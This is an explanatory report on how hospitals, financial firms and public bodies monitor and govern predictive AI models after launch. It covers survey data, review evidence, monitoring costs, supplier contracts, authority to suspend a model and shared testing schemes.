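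In 2024, 37% of independent hospitals had predictive models, compared with 86% of hospitals in systems. Among hospitals with these models, those in systems were more likely to report monitoring most of them. But because hospitals in systems used predictive AI so much more often, about 33% of all hospitals in systems used it without reporting that they monitored most of it, compared with about 23% of all independent hospitals.

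Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* cites an earlier analysis in *Health Affairs*, which found that hospitals that built their own models were more likely to test them locally than hospitals that used models from their electronic health record supplier. Hospitals with higher profit margins also tested more. Hospitals that build a model already have the data and staff to test it, while those that buy one may assume the supplier has tested it. In 2024, 80% of hospitals with predictive AI got at least some of it from their record supplier.

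### What UK financial firms understand about their AI

The UK's main survey of financial firms, from 2024, covered 118 firms. Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* reports that 75% of them were already using AI and that outside suppliers provided a third of all AI uses, up from 17% in 2022. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), written with the Financial Conduct Authority, reports that 17% of the uses relied on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most chatbots.

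According to techUK, a trade association, 46% of the firms surveyed said they only partly understood the AI they used, and they understood suppliers' systems less well. Yet 84% had a person accountable for their AI framework. If both percentages refer to the same firms, at least 30% had an accountable person but only partly understood their AI. That person can still demand tests or stop a purchase, but will find it hard to judge a supplier's explanation of why loan defaults have risen.

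Over half of the firms reported nine or more governance components. Counting components doesn't show whether they work together, since a bank could have a policy, a committee and a register of models and still ignore a failed back-test. The survey covers AI in general, so it can't show how well lenders understand their credit models. It also predates most use of AI agents. In a 2026 letter reproduced by RegAlert, the Bank said it would run a fourth survey that year.

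### Training and oversight in public bodies

Unlike survey percentages, interviews and case studies can explain why similar rules lead to different results. *Responsible AI Governance in the Public Sector* (Gagua, van der Voort and colleagues, 2025) reviews 21 studies of public bodies in areas such as welfare, immigration and education. Nine of the studies came from Scandinavia, so the findings may not apply to a school district in Texas, but the problems they describe could arise in any exam authority.

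Training helped staff interpret the output of AI systems in some organisations, but in others it made them rely on the output more and weakened their oversight. A survey that counts how many education authorities train their staff would therefore not show how many have better reviewers. An authority could test whether training improved its markers' reviewing by giving them a set of essays with known scoring errors before and after the training.

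Impact assessments often started well but became paperwork, because the organisations cared more about completing the document than acting on it. Exam authorities that will have to assess effects on fundamental rights under the EU's AI Act could face the same problem. Audits worked better where regulation was strong and the organisation had the capacity to respond. Some oversight bodies came too late to influence the system or lacked the power to change it.

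### Practices that published studies don't mention

Monitoring appears much rarer in published studies than in the surveys. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) examined 25 reviews of how hospitals evaluate and oversee AI after its development. The reviews consistently recommended monitoring after launch but contained few examples of it in routine care.

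*Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, a 2024 review by Andersen and colleagues, provides the clearest figures. A third of its 39 sources were opinion papers or narrative reviews, and another third were simulations. Only nine described monitoring methods that had been tested or used in clinical practice, and only one described the clinical use of a method for monitoring fairness. Another review, by Khan and colleagues, found that of 25 frameworks for introducing clinical AI, 21 covered planning but six covered improvement after launch.

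El Arab and colleagues warn that their review can't show how common monitoring is, partly because many of the reviews it covers may draw on the same sources. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026), by much of the same team, found 18 original studies. The direct evidence from live systems was limited, mostly from rich countries and skewed towards radiology.

*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, November 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI but doesn't identify the review. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing, but none of the studies reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after launch. Yesil concludes that monitoring after launch was "entirely absent". That doesn't follow, because a hospital may oversee a system without anyone describing it in a paper. Researchers often write up a project around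 the time of its launch, before there is any long-term oversight to describe.

None of the 12 studies mentions formal oversight by clinicians, but this is weak evidence that hospitals lack it. Suppose half of all deployments have such oversight, but only one in ten of the papers about those deployments mentions it. Each paper then has a 5% chance of mentioning oversight, and there is a 54% chance that none of 12 papers does. Still, other hospitals can't learn from these papers how to organise such oversight.

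Surveys probably overstate how many hospitals monitor their AI tools, since a hospital can report monitoring after a single check. The true share of hospitals with sustained monitoring may well lie between the survey figures and the near-zero share that the published studies suggest.

### Cost, missing outcomes and contracts

Monitoring takes time from skilled staff. The American Heart Association's *Top Things to Know* says existing frameworks are often too burdensome to use, particularly for health systems with less money. It recommends matching the frequency of checks to the risk.

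Suppose one check of a model takes 15 hours of work by an analyst and a clinician. A hospital that checks 20 models every quarter needs 1,200 hours a year, about two-thirds of a full-time post. At $100 an hour, that costs $120,000. If it checks only the four riskiest models every quarter and the other 16 once a year, it needs 480 hours. A small hospital with three models needs at most 180 hours, a tenth of a post, but it can't easily hire someone who understands both statistics and clinical care for so few hours.

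Checking an AI tool takes more work when existing records don't show what its output should have been. A hospital can work out from its records which patients developed sepsis, but not what an AI-drafted note should have contained. Someone has to compare the note with the recording of the consultation. At ten minutes each, checking 200 notes would take about 33 hours, and it would be impossible if the supplier had already deleted the recordings.

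Contracts can remove that obstacle or create it. A column in Clinical Leader (2026) argues that organisations running clinical research should insist on documentation of how a supplier validated its tool, and on a right to audit the tool or have an outsider evaluate it. A hospital could ask for the same terms, and would also benefit from the right to export every score, test an update before it goes live and share the results with other hospitals. Bank supervisors expect lenders to validate the models they buy, so a bank has reason to refuse a contract that prevents validation.

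The difficulty of changing suppliers limits a hospital's bargaining power. In the survey of 233 health systems, 80% said their existing suppliers, or firms working with those suppliers, had a significant advantage over new ones. Integration with existing software saves work, but a supplier that knows its customers will stay has less reason to grant them access for testing.

Hospitals also get some AI without signing a new contract. Digital Health Insights' *Health systems stood up AI governance for launch* (2026) reports a discussion in which health technology leaders contrasted new tools with AI features that suppliers switch on in software the hospital already has. A committee examines the new tools but may never see these features. A hospital could close this gap by requiring suppliers to announce each new AI feature and leave it off until somebody approves it.

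### Who can switch a system off

In the 2024 hospital survey, two-thirds of hospitals using predictive AI said that a predictive AI committee or task force was accountable for evaluating their models, 60% named department heads and 41% named IT staff. Three-quarters named more than one of the listed options, and a quarter named four. Only 3% said that none of the listed people or committees was accountable.

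HLTH (2026), a company that organises health technology conferences, nevertheless claims in its account of a June 2026 roundtable that no single team in most health systems is really accountable for AI after launch. Responsibility is divided among IT, clinical quality staff and the chief medical officer's office. This is an impression from a discussion, not a measurement, but it is compatible with the survey, because if four groups are accountable for evaluating a model, each may expect another to act.

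The people accountable for evaluating a system may also lack the power to stop it. Suppose a laboratory connection fails on a Saturday night, and a hospital's deterioration score starts to rate very ill patients as low-risk. The AI committee next meets in three weeks. An IT technician can turn off the score but has no authority to change clinical care, and the senior doctor on duty, who does, doesn't know how to turn it off. This hospital could have every group in the survey, and the score would still run until Monday.

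A hospital that doesn't know who can suspend an AI tool could fix this by naming one doctor and one technician on each shift who can do so together, and by having them rehearse it. A survey could then reveal more by asking hospitals who could suspend their most widely used model tonight and when someone last did so. A hospital that couldn't name anyone would know it needed to give someone that authority, though one that had never suspended a model might have had no reason to.

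### One model from request to retirement

After early mistakes, Reid Health, a health system in Indiana, changed how it starts AI projects. Its chief information officer, Muhammad Siddiqui, told Becker's Hospital Review (*AI regrets?*) that "a promising tool is not a good enough reason to start". Staff now define the operational need and the result they want before they look at any AI product. They consult clinicians, set up governance early and track the tool's success after launch.

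Suppose a hospital of this kind considers a model that predicts which patients will fall. The ward manager first has to state how many patients fall now and how much improvement would justify the cost. The review committee asks whether a simpler measure, such as more frequent nurse visits, would work as well. This takes 20 hours of staff time.

The hospital then runs the model silently for three months, so that staff can compare its scores with actual falls before any nurse sees the scores. Tikhomirov and colleagues, cited by El Arab and colleagues, reviewed 75 such silent trials and found that models often did worse in them than in earlier tests on past data. The team also agrees in advance on the lowest acceptable accuracy, the largest acceptable number of alerts and who is responsible. This stage takes 120 hours, and training 120 nurses for half an hour each takes another 60 hours.

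After launch, the team reviews the model every quarter for three years. Each review takes 15 hours, for a total of 180. In the third year, the model misses its accuracy target twice in a row and the supplier can't say why, so the named owner withdraws it. Staff first check that nurses can return to the earlier method of assessing risk, and they keep the model's logs in case a patient later complains. The withdrawal takes 40 hours.

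The whole process takes 420 hours, 220 of them after launch. A hospital that funds the project only until nurses start using the model therefore pays for less than half of the work. The health technology leaders in the Digital Health Insights article likewise said that committees to approve new tools exist almost everywhere, but that it is much less clear who checks a tool 18 months later.

### Shared testing or local control

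Institutions that can't do all this work alone could share some of it. According to HIT Consultant (2026), the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, launched a voluntary certification for the responsible use of AI in June 2026. It covers five areas, including governance. The American Heart Association already collects data from hospitals in registries to improve the quality of care. In *Pragmatic Approaches to the Evaluation and Monitoring of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, it presents these registries and its partnerships as a way to test and monitor AI. The FDA's contract with ECRI is another attempt to pool hospitals' data.

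The case for sharing is strongest for small institutions. Five hospitals with ten labelled cases a week each could detect a rise in missed cases from 2% to 4% in about eight weeks by pooling their data, instead of 39 weeks working alone. They can also share an analyst. If a supplier's update is the cause, one investigation can serve all five, and a shared register of which hospital uses which version would show who else needs a warning.

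Pooling data works badly when a fault affects only one hospital. If missed cases rise from 2% to 4% at one of the five hospitals, the combined rate rises to 2.4%, and the shared service would need a little over three years to detect the change reliably. The affected hospital would do better to watch its own data for missing inputs and investigate individual errors. It still has to choose an alert threshold that suits its own patients.

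Certification is voluntary, so the first hospitals to apply are likely to be those that already have good oversight. Comparing certified hospitals with the rest would therefore make the programme look more effective than it is. A certificate for a hospital's procedures also doesn't show that a particular model works there. And if hospitals treat certification as an end in itself, they may produce the kind of paperwork that Gagua and colleagues found in public bodies. The Joint Commission could reduce this risk by choosing a model at random during each inspection and asking to see that model's latest results and the decision that followed.

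The American Hospital Association wants suppliers to do more to evaluate their AI devices after hospitals start using them. In its December 2025 reply to the FDA, it asked for standards for these evaluations, with stricter requirements for riskier devices, and for help with the necessary infrastructure. Suppliers know their own software and can compare results across customers, and hundreds of hospitals would not have to repeat the same test. But a supplier has a commercial interest in a good result and can't see whether nurses on a particular ward act on its alerts.

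Suppliers and shared services could reasonably run the tests that are the same everywhere, such as checking whether an update has changed a model's scores on a standard set of cases. Hospitals would keep the decisions that depend on their own patients and staff, including whether to stop using a model. A shared service could warn 50 hospitals on the same day that an update was faulty, but each hospital would still need someone on duty who could turn the model off.
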